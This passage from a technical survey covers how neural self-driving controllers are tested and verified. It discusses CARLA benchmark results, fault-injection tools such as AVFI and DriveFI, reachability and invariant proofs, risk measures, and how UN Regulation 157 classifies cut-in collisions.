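CARLA has a server that simulates a town and a client program that drives the car. The client receives camera images and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. The 2017 version had two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. Testers set the number of cars and pedestrians and a random seed, and the same seed produces the same traffic. The server reports the car's exact position, the accumulated impact of its collisions, and the share of its footprint that lies over the opposite lane or the pavement, so violations can be counted without a human observer. CARLA now also lets testers record a simulation and replay it exactly. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still included both original towns among its test roads.

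The first benchmark compared three drivers. One was a modular system in which neural networks recognised the road and obstacles, hand-written rules chose a path, and a conventional controller followed it. The imitation-learned driver was a single network trained to copy about 14 hours of recorded driving. The third, also a single network, learned by trial and error over the equivalent of 12 days, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and for leaving the lane.

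The hardest task was a trip among other cars and pedestrians, on average 770 metres long in Town 1 and 360 metres in Town 2. A trip succeeded if the car arrived within the time needed to drive the best route at 10 km/h. The drivers could ignore traffic lights and speed limits, and a collision did not end the trip. All three drivers had learned or been tuned in Town 1 and were new to Town 2. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the average distance between violations of each type. The table converts these distances to rates and sums them across types.

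| Driver | Town | Trips completed | Collisions per km | Lane and pavement violations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 1 (familiar) | 77% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Imitation-learned | 1 (familiar) | 83% | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Trial and error | 1 (familiar) | 7% | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Modular | 2 (new) | 24% | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Imitation-learned | 2 (new) | 38% | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Trial and error | 2 (new) | 2% | 7.2 | 6.7 |

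In Town 1 the imitation-learned network finished more trips than the modular system but had three times as many collisions. It hit something about once every two trips, and a trip still counted as a success if the car drove on and arrived in time. Its 83% success rate is therefore weak evidence of safe driving.

The change of town mattered more than the choice between these two drivers. In Town 2, the imitation-learned network's collision rate rose sevenfold and the modular system's rose more than twentyfold. New weather in Town 1 barely changed the share of trips the network finished (82% against 83%). Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town. A violation rate for this network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the network was tested on the roads it was trained on.

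CARLA's benchmark records a lane or pavement violation when more than 30% of the car's footprint is over the wrong surface, and records another for every two seconds the car stays there. Ten seconds on the pavement therefore counts as five violations, the same as five separate one-second trips onto it. The total mixes how often a car strays with how long it stays on the wrong surface.

Some of the figures are based on very few events. In the new weather, the imitation-learned network drove an average of 57.3 km between entries into the opposite lane and "more than 57" km between entries onto the pavement, which suggests that the whole test covered about 57 km and included only one entry into the opposite lane. One event in 57 km is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 10 km to more than 2,000 km between events.

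### AVFI: the same driver with faults

The benchmark measured controllers running without faults. In June 2018, Jha and colleagues presented AVFI in a two-page workshop paper. They placed a program between CARLA's imitation-learned driver and the simulator.

The driver's design comes from *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017). Its network takes an image from one forward camera, the car's speed and a route instruction, and outputs steering, throttle and brake. The training data came from a person who drove the simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, stayed below 60 km/h, and ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a rule about red lights would be pointless for a network trained this way.

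The program injects AVFI's four classes of fault at different points. It can add data faults to the camera frame before it reaches the network, and hardware faults to the control command before it reaches the car. For a timing fault, the program holds back the network's output for a chosen number of frames, then replays or drops it. Machine-learning faults go into the network itself. Besides mission success and the two rates per kilometre, AVFI reports the time from the fault to the violation, which is useful for designing a safety layer because it is how long the layer has to react.

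Jha and colleagues published results for camera faults and delays. The camera faults were two kinds of image noise, a solid patch, a transparent patch and water drops on the lens. Success rates fell and violations per kilometre rose, and both varied more between test scenarios than they did without a fault.

Delaying the network's output had a clearer effect. The team tested delays of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 frames, and violations per kilometre increased sharply. The longest delay was two seconds, during which a car travels 11 metres at 20 km/h and 33 metres at 60 km/h.

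Besides adding distance, a delay can make the network overcorrect. Without a delay, if the car drifts to the right, the network steers left and eases off once the next image shows the car moving back. With a delay of 30 frames, the next 30 images still show the car on the right, so the network keeps issuing commands to steer left. These take effect one after another and carry the car past the centre of the lane, and the network then overcorrects in the other direction. Every output can be right for the image that produced it, so a test that compares outputs with images one by one would not detect the problem.

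Jha and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They don't give the number of runs or the town, though CARLA's benchmark shows how much the town matters. Their plot for delays has a scale that goes up to 60 violations per kilometre, but they don't print the values or say how they separated one violation from the next. Under CARLA's two-second rule, a car that drifts onto the pavement and crawls along it can collect dozens of violations per kilometre from one mistake. The researchers published no results for hardware or machine-learning faults, although AVFI can inject both. Since success and violations both became more variable, they suggest that the fall in one is linked to the rise in the other, but showing this would require both figures for each run.

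The biggest gap is how often such faults occur. A constant two-second delay may be common in a badly designed system and practically impossible in a good one. AVFI measured the effects of a fault when it is present, so its results don't give the rate of violations that delay causes on the road.

### DriveFI: predicting which faults matter

AVFI's driver had one camera and one network, so a bad image or a late output directly affected how the car drove. A production system has several sensors and many software modules, and a fault can disappear at any stage. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) traced faults through NVIDIA's driving software, from a flipped bit in a processor to a wrong value in the software, a wrong command to the car, and finally a broken safety rule. The car had to be able to stop before the point of collision at all times and stay within half a metre of the lane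 centre. NVIDIA's software is proprietary, so the paper describes the method but gives no results.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues reported numbers the same year in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which introduced a tool called DriveFI and applied it to NVIDIA's driving system and Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.0. Both systems use neural networks mainly to perceive the road and conventional software for later stages, so the results concern a whole driving system more than a single neural controller.

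DriveFI's central quantity is a safety margin, the difference between two distances:

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel before it hits anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The tool computes both distances along the road and sideways, and it treats lane boundaries as objects, so a lane departure also uses up the margin $\delta$. The car is safe while $\delta$ is above zero in both directions. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or less with it.

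Simulating every fault to find the critical ones takes too long, so DriveFI predicts the margin with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence others. The variables include the software's estimates of nearby objects, the commands it issues, and the car's speed and heading. The diagram follows the software's structure and covers three successive moments. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it. DriveFI learns the weights from simulated runs, some normal and some with random faults.

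DriveFI starts the search by running the scenario without faults and recording every variable at every moment. Then, for each moment in the recording and each possible fault, it sets the affected variable to its corrupted value. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep their recorded values. The model predicts the car's speed, heading and steering angle at the next moment, and DriveFI uses the equations for an emergency stop to calculate a new stopping distance from them. If no margin remains, DriveFI adds the fault to its list and later runs it in the simulator.

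In ordinary driving, a wide-open throttle is a sign that the road ahead is clear, because the software accelerates only then. A model that treated a corrupted throttle as an observation would therefore give a low probability to an obstacle ahead. DriveFI instead sets the throttle's value and cuts the arrows leading into that variable, so opening the throttle does not change the model's estimate of where the car ahead is.

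In one example, the car was travelling at 33.5 m/s (121 km/h) when another driver started changing lanes in front of it, which cut its margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then changed the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. If the same fault had occurred a few seconds earlier, the car would have had a margin of 20 metres. Since the model predicts only one moment ahead, it will tend to flag faults that occur when the margin is already thin.

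The full search covered three city scenarios in CARLA with Apollo driving. Each scenario had 2,400 scenes, one per camera frame, and 41 types of fault, such as setting the brake to its maximum or deleting an obstacle, which makes 98,400 candidate faults per scenario. At nine minutes a run, simulating every fault in one scenario would take 615 days.

DriveFI flagged 561 faults as critical across the three scenarios. When the team simulated them, 460 (82%) led to a hazard, defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle ahead or drifting more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. Nearly all the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian. The 460 faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes, for example when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. One scenario had no critical faults because all the other cars were in another lane.

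Jha and colleagues say that DriveFI was 3,690 times faster than simulating everything. That figure compares 615 days of simulation for one scenario with the less than four hours DriveFI took to pick the faults in all three, and it leaves out the roughly 54 hours the team then spent simulating those faults. At nine minutes a run, simulating everything in all three scenarios would take about 1,845 days, against 58 hours for the whole DriveFI search, so the speedup is closer to 760-fold. This estimate still leaves out the runs that trained the model.

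The 82% also applies only to the flagged faults. Nobody simulated the other 294,639 candidates, so the number of dangerous faults the model missed is unknown.

### Do random faults or selected faults give the better measure?

In the same study, about 5,000 runs with random faults, spread over several weeks, produced no hazards. In another 2,400 runs, the team flipped bits in the graphics processors running NVIDIA's system. Of these faults, 1.9% silently changed a command to the car, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang, which Jha and colleagues expect a backup system to handle. They say the rest had no effect because the software recalculates its commands many times a second, combines several sensors and smooths its outputs, and because most scenes have nothing close enough to hit.

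A tester who ran only DriveFI's 5,000 random faults would report a violation rate of zero, with a 95% upper limit of 0.06% per fault. The 460 hazards caused by its selected faults support the usual lesson that a low average under random faults reveals little about the worst ones. But the two sets of runs are hard to compare, because a software mismatch meant that the selected faults ran only on Apollo and the random processor faults only on NVIDIA's system. If all 5,000 random runs had been drawn from the list of 295,200 candidate faults, about eight should have produced a hazard, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 2,400. The random runs must have sampled largely different faults, different software or both.

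Random faults can also cause many hazards. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, corrupted OpenPilot's radar, camera and speed data from a random moment until the end of each run, and 29.0% of 5,640 runs had a hazard. In a second set of 5,640 runs, they injected the fault only while the car was in a dangerous situation, such as closing in on the car ahead, and 35.8% of the faults that took effect led to a hazard. The dangerous situation never arose in about a third of these runs, so only 23.3% of all 5,640 had a hazard, fewer than with random timing. The random faults probably caused hazards in more runs because they lasted until the end of the run, whereas the guided ones ended when the dangerous situation did.

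Persistent faults also did more harm in a later CARLA test by Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*. Their driver, Learning by Cheating, completed 96 of 120 trips when no faults were injected. It completed 4 of 20 when one randomly chosen internal value of the network was corrupted at every step, by as much as 1,000 in either direction, and 16 of 20 when a single weight was randomly damaged. Most random faults seem to change nothing when they are brief and the system has redundant sensors, but this seems much less true of lasting faults in a system that depends on one network.

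A serious objection to DriveFI's approach is that choosing the worst faults can't give a rate, because faults don't occur in that proportion in real driving. Only random sampling shows how often things go wrong. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, estimated such a rate for a network that drives from camera images on a simulated stretch of motorway, with no injected faults. They drew the other cars' positions, speeds and driving styles at random from a model of recorded traffic, and counted the runs in which the time to a collision fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.22 seconds, 50,000 runs with ordinary random sampling gave 11.3 dangerous runs per 100,000, with a standard error of 4.6. Another 50,000 runs with importance sampling gave 5.9 per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.8.

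The weighted estimate is more precise, but it was lower than the plain one at all four thresholds tested. At 0.24 seconds, the weighted estimate was 19 per 100,000 and the plain one was 43, a larger difference than their standard errors comfortably allow. Weighted estimates tend to be too low when the sampling misses some kinds of failure, so the plain random runs were a useful check. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, later applied the weighted method to OpenPilot.

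As the objection says, DriveFI's 82% is not a rate of anything on the road. For faults that really are random, such as bits flipped by stray radiation, the average is also the figure that matters. In a hypothetical example, if a car suffered one such fault every 1,000 hours and at most 0.06% of them caused a hazard, it would have at most one hazard in about 1.7 million hours, or 50 million miles at 30 mph. That is nearly a hundred times rarer than reported crashes among human drivers. Some of the faults in that 0.06% may be severe, but they would add little to the overall danger.

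But random sampling estimates a real rate only if it draws faults as often as they occur. O'Kelly and colleagues could draw from recorded traffic, whereas the fault studies drew evenly from a list someone had written. In the random runs by Rubaiyat and colleagues, 980 of the 5,640 faults altered a distance measurement from the camera that the software barely used, and none of them caused a hazard. Without those 980, the hazard rate would have been 35% instead of 29%, with no change to the car or its software.

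Real faults don't strike at random moments. A bug that drops an obstacle just as the software registers it will appear whenever a new pedestrian does, which is one of the moments DriveFI found critical. A randomly timed fault would hit one of the 68 critical scenes in fewer than 1% of runs, but this bug would hit one every time. For software bugs, and for attackers who choose their moment, searching for the worst faults reflects the real danger more closely than averaging over random ones.

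The two approaches can also be combined by sampling dangerous faults more often and weighting the results, as with scenarios. *ISimDL* (2023) applies importance sampling to faults in neural networks. Doing this for a whole drive is harder because existing methods scale badly to systems that make long sequences of decisions, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. The weighting also requires that every fault have some chance of selection, and DriveFI never selected the faults its model had not flagged. A simple remedy would be to simulate a random sample of the unflagged faults too. Simulating 3,000 of them would take about 19 days at nine minutes a run. If none produced a hazard, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the model had missed fewer than about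 300 dangerous faults in the three scenarios.

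## 2019 to 2025: proofs and safety margins set against simulated runs

Random samples of scenarios or faults can put a limit on how many dangerous cases a tester has missed, but they can't show that there are none. A proof can show that, within stated limits, no run of a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings breaks the rule, including runs that nobody has simulated. By 2019 a few tools could attempt this for the whole closed loop, not only for the network, but they could handle only small networks.

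### Bounding every state the car can reach

Reachability analysis covers all runs from a range of starting gaps and speeds at once. The tool works out which commands the network could give anywhere in that range, then calculates a new range that is certain to contain the car's next state. It repeats this for every control step. If none of the ranges overlaps a wall or another car, no run from the starting range can end in a collision.

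In an invented example, a car is 40 to 41 metres behind another car that is driving at a steady speed, and the gap is closing at 5 to 5.2 m/s. The tool finds that the network brakes at between 1.5 and 2 m/s² throughout this range. After 0.1 seconds, the gap must be between 39.49 and 40.51 metres and the closing speed between 4.8 and 5.05 m/s. Both ranges are slightly wider than before because the tool combines the highest closing speed with the weakest braking, even if the network brakes hardest when it is closing fastest. This excess builds up over many steps, so the ranges may eventually include a collision that would not happen in any actual run. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the controller is unsafe. The usual remedy is to split the starting range into small pieces and repeat the calculation for each one.

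Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives at up to 2.4 m/s along a corridor with right-angled turns. A laser scanner measures the distance to the walls in many directions, and the network converts these distances into a steering angle. The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough for one turn, wherever it started in a 20-centimetre strip.

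The team trained 12 networks that used 21 of the scanner's rays and had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. All learned by trial and error, six with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a later variant designed for more stable training. The tool proved the rule for seven networks, five trained with TD3 and two with DDPG. It ran out of time on the other four DDPG networks and crashed on the remaining TD3 network.

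Even the successful proofs were slow. For one of the DDPG networks, the team had to cut the strip into 100 pieces of two millimetres, and each took 69 minutes on average, or about 115 hours of computing in total. About a tenth of that time went on the network and most of it on the car and the laser rays, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow both possibilities. With 41 rays, two of the 100 pieces were still unfinished after a day, and no proof succeeded with 61 rays, while the full scan has 1,081.

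### The proved networks on a real track

The team then ran all 12 networks on the real car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is easier than keeping 0.3 metres away. The model assumes that every ray returns the distance to a wall. In a real corridor, shiny surfaces deflect some rays, and the scanner then reports that nothing is there. Each network therefore drove ten runs with most of the shiny surfaces covered and ten with the corridor left as it was. Grouping the results by proof and by training algorithm gives these totals:

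| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, corridor unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 (92%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 (90%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |

One of the proved DDPG networks was safe in 9 of 10 runs when the surfaces were covered and in 0 of 10 in the unmodified corridor. A larger DDPG network without a proof had the same results. The training algorithm mattered far more than whether a network had a proof.

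With the surfaces covered, the networks with proofs hit a wall in six of their 70 runs, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to laser faults that the covers did not eliminate. Networks without a proof did just as well. The team concludes that the proofs correlated strongly with safe driving in this setting, but the counts support only the narrower claim that the model described the covered corridor fairly well.

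How hard a network was to prove safe predicted crashes better than whether the proof succeeded. The five proved TD3 networks needed 40 pieces of five millimetres each, and 45 of their 50 runs in the unmodified corridor were safe. The two proved DDPG networks needed the 100 smaller pieces, and 2 of their 20 runs were safe. A network that needs small pieces tends to react strongly to small changes in its input, which would also make a missing ray more dangerous. But all the easy proofs were for TD3 networks, so the difference may again come only from the training algorithm. Also, two DDPG networks with no proof had 8 safe runs out of 10.

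Simulation could have revealed the problem if it had included missing rays. When the team deleted five rays near the corner in the simulator, the network that had scored 0 of 10 was safe in 24% of runs, compared with 75% for one of the small TD3 networks. The team did not manage to train a network that handled the missing rays reliably.

### Proofs that hold for a trip of any length

A guarantee that lasts seven seconds is of limited use on a motorway. An invariant has no such time limit. It is a condition that holds at the start, rules out a collision, and, if it holds before a control step, still holds after it. The condition therefore holds after every step, however long the trip.

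Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to transfer such a proof to a particular network. An engineer first specifies which actions are allowed in each state and proves that any controller that keeps to them preserves the invariant. A separate tool then checks whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state that satisfies the invariant. If the network never does, the proof covers it too. This check doesn't have to follow the car through time, so no error builds up from step to step.

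Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a car following others in a single motorway lane. KeYmaera X is the program that checks the engineer's part of the proof. The invariant states that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching, even if the car ahead braked as hard as any car can and the controlled car only as hard as its brakes guarantee. Write $g$ for the clear road between the cars, $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ for their speeds, $b$ for the guaranteed braking and $b_{\max}$ for the hardest possible braking. The condition is then

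$$g > \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Braking is always allowed. Any other action is allowed only if the gap is large enough for the car to carry it out for one full reaction time and then brake safely. With invented values of 4 m/s² for $b$, 5 m/s² for $b_{\max}$ and a reaction time of one second, two cars travelling at 30 m/s satisfy the invariant when the gap is more than 22.5 metres. The controlled car may hold its speed only if the gap is more than 52.5 metres, and may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if it is more than 69 metres. A network that holds its speed with a gap of 40 metres fails the check, although most of the time the car ahead would not brake hard and there would be no collision.

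### Two motorway networks and their crashes

Prebet and colleagues trained a network in highway-env, an open-source motorway simulator, to choose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating based on the positions and speeds of the cars. They tried to prove it safe behind a single car, but the verification tool found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Each region is a set of states in which braking would have kept the car safe, but the network held its speed or accelerated without enough room to do so safely.

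The team then used states from these regions to look for actual crashes in the simulator. They found 538 in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. They found 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

They trained a second, smaller network to improve on the first. In its training, 80% of the starting states satisfied the invariant, and each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. They also assumed the car's brakes always deliver 5 m/s². This time they checked the network with one to four other cars on the road.

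| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes found from the regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from the regions, emergency stops | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes from random starts, emergency stops | 996 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

Retraining removed the problem according to the random test but made things worse according to the crashes found from the regions. Neither comparison is fair. The tool picked the states behind the region crashes because the network behaves badly in them, so those crashes don't give a crash rate, and the tool checked the retrained network against a wider range of traffic. The random test was harder for the first network, which was trained with full braking but tested with only the weakest braking that the specification allows.

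Finding no crashes from 1,000 random starts is compatible with finding 8,713 from selected starts. By the zero-failure formula, 1,000 runs without a crash only bound the crash rate at about 0.3%, and only for starts drawn the same way. In 221 of the retrained network's crashes, even an emergency stop by the controlled car didn't prevent the collision, which should be impossible under the proof. Prebet and colleagues traced these cases to the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps the contradiction disappeared, but the network still crashed in almost all of these cases when it was driving.

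### Why ordinary simulation missed the crashes

Both networks drove flawlessly in the kind of simulation used to train them. The other cars in highway-env follow a formula developed to study traffic jams, under which the car ahead rarely brakes hard, so training did little to teach the first network to keep its distance. The simulator also always gave the car full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes. The simulated starting positions seem to have covered only a small part of the possible ones, since the tool found many starts that led to crashes even in ordinary traffic.

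Running more simulations of the same kind would have repeated all three mistakes. The retrained network had been trained on many emergency stops, and random testing still missed its weaknesses. The team had to thin out the traffic to generate enough valid starts, which probably made awkward arrangements of several cars rarer.

### The proof as a safety layer

A network that fails the proof can still be used if a safety layer checks its actions against the same condition during driving. Prebet and colleagues built two such layers around the first network: a monitor that replaces a forbidden action with braking, and a shield that picks the allowed action the network rates highest. In the emergency-stop test, where the network alone had crashed 996 times in 1,000, neither protected version crashed. Both had an average training reward of 16.5, compared with 5.4 for the network alone. The shielded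 version held its speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored version never did.

The shield is designed to switch off when the world departs from the model. The simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, so the team had to loosen the limits before the shield worked. How such layers perform when the network or its inputs are faulty is a separate question.

Reachability can also run as a safety layer, without any proof about the network. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tests this on the same type of small racing car. Twenty times a second, the software takes the network's latest command and calculates, in up to 25 milliseconds, every position the car could reach in the next second. If any of them overlaps an obstacle, a simpler controller takes over until the network's commands have looked safe for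 1.5 seconds. This works for networks of any size, including one that steers from camera images. But the simpler controller has not been proven safe, so the method guarantees that the danger is detected but not that the car avoids it.

### Risk computed from the margin

Proofs are infeasible for most driving networks, but a tester can still learn more from a set of runs than how many broke the rule. Lindemann and colleagues described the worst runs using the margin, which is how far each run was from breaking the rule. The value-at-risk at the 95% level is the margin that all but the worst 5% of runs meet or exceed. They write it with the opposite sign, so that a larger number means more risk. The conditional value-at-risk is the average margin in those worst runs.

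Reading the 95% level straight from a sample would ignore luck, so the method adds an allowance:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence. For 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the allowance is about five percentage points. To guarantee a margin for 85% of runs, the tester therefore has to report the margin that about 90% of the sampled runs kept. For a 95% guarantee, the tester has to report nearly the smallest margin in the sample.

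The team tested four lane-keeping networks on five rules. Two of the networks had limited inputs and drove badly. One of them broke the 2.25-metre rule in 99.5% of its runs, and the other, which had to estimate its position in the lane from camera images, broke it in 63.6%. The two networks with full information, the imitator and the one with a learned safety boundary, make the more interesting comparison. Each cell gives the imitator's result and then the boundary network's:

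| Rule | Runs that broke it | Average margin, at least | Margin in 95% of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m of the path | 2.5% / 13.7% | 0.25 / 0.38 | −0.46 / −1.13 |
| Settle within 1.25 m of the path in the first 5 s | 0% / 0.2% | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.32 / −0.06 |
| After 10 s, correct any larger drift within 5 s | 29.7% / 2.6% | −0.13 / −0.13 | −0.25 / −0.06 |
| Turn back towards the path within 2 s of drifting | 0% / 0% | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.13 / 0.32 |

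On the drift rule, the two networks have nearly the same average margin, although the imitator broke the rule 11 times as often. Neither network broke the turning rule, so the violation count can't distinguish them. Their margins differ, but which network does better depends on how far into the bad runs the tester looks. The imitator does better at the 90% level (0.54 against 0.44), and the boundary network does better at the 95% level. A tester who chooses the level after seeing the results can therefore choose which network comes out ahead.

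The bounds on the conditional value-at-risk were too wide to be useful with this much data. For the imitator on the 2.25-metre rule, the upper and lower bounds were 3.8 metres apart, although the team had capped all margins to a range only 3.5 metres wide. The other figures are more informative, but they all come from the same double left turn, driven at 20 km/h.

### Guarantees that allow for exceptions

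A different compromise keeps the form of a proof but allows a small, stated chance of being wrong. For example, the guarantee might be that, with 99.9% confidence, the car avoids a collision in at least 99% of emergency-braking scenarios. Computer scientists call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. "Approximately" refers to the 1% of scenarios that may still go wrong, and "probably" to the 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading.

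The simplest way to get it is again the zero-failure calculation, which here requires 688 random scenarios without a crash, regardless of the network's size or internal structure.

A more elaborate method also shows which scenarios are dangerous. The tester trains a small stand-in network that takes a scenario's parameters, such as the other car's speed and how hard it brakes, and predicts the smallest distance to that car during a run. The tester then simulates 688 new random scenarios and records the largest error in the predictions. With 99.9% confidence, the error is no larger than this in at least 99% of all scenarios. The stand-in is small enough for a proof tool, which checks whether the predicted distance, minus the largest error, stays above a safe distance across the whole range of parameters. If the check fails, the tester can split the range to find which combinations of parameters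 cause the failure.

The formal guarantee is 99% with or without the stand-in, but using the stand-in also gives a map of the risky combinations. A 99% guarantee still allows a 1% crash rate, which would be terrible for emergency braking. Lowering that limit to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 6.9 million runs without a crash. These percentages hold only for scenarios drawn the way the tester drew them, usually evenly across each range.

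### What the proofs take for granted

The proof for the racing car assumes a constant throttle, one shape of corridor and a scanner whose rays all hit a wall. The motorway proof allows reaction times and braking strength to vary, but it assumes that the car has exact values for every position and speed, that its brakes never fall below the guaranteed strength, and that no vehicle changes lanes. When there are other cars further ahead, the check on the network also assumes that each one is faster than the car behind it.

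The easy cut-in described earlier, in which a car at 24 m/s moves in 20 metres ahead of one at 30 m/s, falls outside the proof because the invariant requires a gap of about 55 metres with the invented braking values above. Gentle braking would prevent a collision if the other car kept its speed, but the proof does not cover this cut-in whether or not the other driver brakes.

A common objection is that a proof about the wrong model can mislead as badly as a test in the wrong scenarios. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions may be invalid if the model represents reality poorly, as it did for the networks that crashed in the unmodified corridor. Prebet and colleagues found another example in the ready-made networks supplied for their study, where the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up after braking,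 because its new target was 15 m/s. The written specification was that braking always slows the car, so a proof based on it would not have applied to those networks. The team therefore trained its own networks with direct control of the brakes.

The objection is right, but it applies even more strongly to tests. A proof can't start until someone has written down its assumptions, and engineers can then check them one at a time, by measuring the brakes or by looking for missing laser rays. The simulated runs assumed that the car ahead rarely brakes hard, but nobody had listed this assumption, and it was discovered only because the attempted proof failed. Some assumptions will fail the check. Other drivers do change lanes on a motorway, so a usable proof would also have to specify how quickly the car must restore its gap after a cut-in.

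## 2020 to 2026: scenario tests in approval rules, and crash records from the road

Regulators face the same problem with cut-ins, because before they approve a self-driving car they must decide which collisions count against it. An early answer is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane while the person in the driver's seat does something else but stays ready to take over on request. The regulation came into force in January 2021. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, it originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

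The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. ISO 34502 has the same aim. The regulation applies this requirement to three motorway events: cut-ins, hard braking by the car ahead, and cut-outs, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped vehicle. The system must avoid hitting the car ahead even if it brakes with full force, unless a cut-in has just shortened the gap.

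### How a cut-in becomes a pass or a fail

For cut-ins, the regulation has a formula that separates the collisions a system must avoid from the rest. Write $g$ for the gap in metres and $u$ for the closing speed in metres per second. The system must avoid a collision if

$$\frac{g}{u} > \frac{u}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

The left side is the time to collision, the number of seconds until the cars touch if neither changes speed. Multiplying both sides by $u$ gives $g > u^2/12 + 0.35\,u$, where the right side is the distance a car closes if it holds its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap is measured when the other car's nearest front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The duty applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

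Take a car travelling at 30 m/s when another car, driving at 18 m/s, cuts in. The closing speed is 12 m/s, so the system must avoid a collision if the gap is more than 16.2 metres. Suppose that a neural controller takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 18 metres, and four runs with different gaps turn out like this:

| Gap at the cut-in | Must the system avoid a collision? | What happens | Verdict |
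|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Yes | The gap shrinks to 2 m, then stops closing | Pass |
| 17 m | Yes | Collision at 3.5 m/s | Fail |
| 16 m | No | Collision at 4.9 m/s | Does not count |
| 5 m | No | Collision at 12 m/s, before braking starts | Does not count |

Counting every collision gives a violation rate of three in four. The regulation excludes two of the runs, so its rate is one in two. The formula also ignores how hard the cars collide, so only the gentlest of the three crashes counts as a failure. A separate clause requires emergency braking when a collision is imminent but sets no limit on impact speed.

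The 20-metre run passes even though the cars come within two metres of each other at motorway speed. After a cut-in, the system must restore its normal following distance as soon as it can without harsh braking, but the regulation sets no time limit.

### The careful driver in the annex

An annex to the regulation describes the same boundary using models of a competent and careful human driver. A crash is preventable if the model driver would have avoided it. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, by European Commission researchers, explains how two such models classify the three motorway events as preventable or unpreventable.

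One driver model starts timing when the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways, which is more than ordinary wandering within a lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 27 metres before the two cars' speeds match. If the other car takes 0.8 seconds to get from the 0.375-metre drift to the reference point past the lane marking, nearly 10 of those metres have gone by then. The model driver therefore avoids the crash if the remaining gap is at least about 17 metres, close to the 16.2 metres in the formula. If the other car takes only 0.4 seconds, the model driver needs 22 metres.

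A computer that reacts in a third of a second could avoid some of the crashes that this model classes as unpreventable. Because the standard is that of a good human driver, an automated car could meet it and still have those crashes.

The other model eases off the accelerator or brakes gently as the risk builds, without waiting for a fixed threshold. Neither model has a firm basis in how people behave in emergencies. In simulations of 38 real cut-in near-crashes, one model generally reacted later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. The other braked much earlier than the humans and seemed too sensitive to small sideways movements. A regulator who relied on the model that reacted late would excuse an automated car for crashes that ordinary drivers had avoided.

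### The European rules and a number for fatalities

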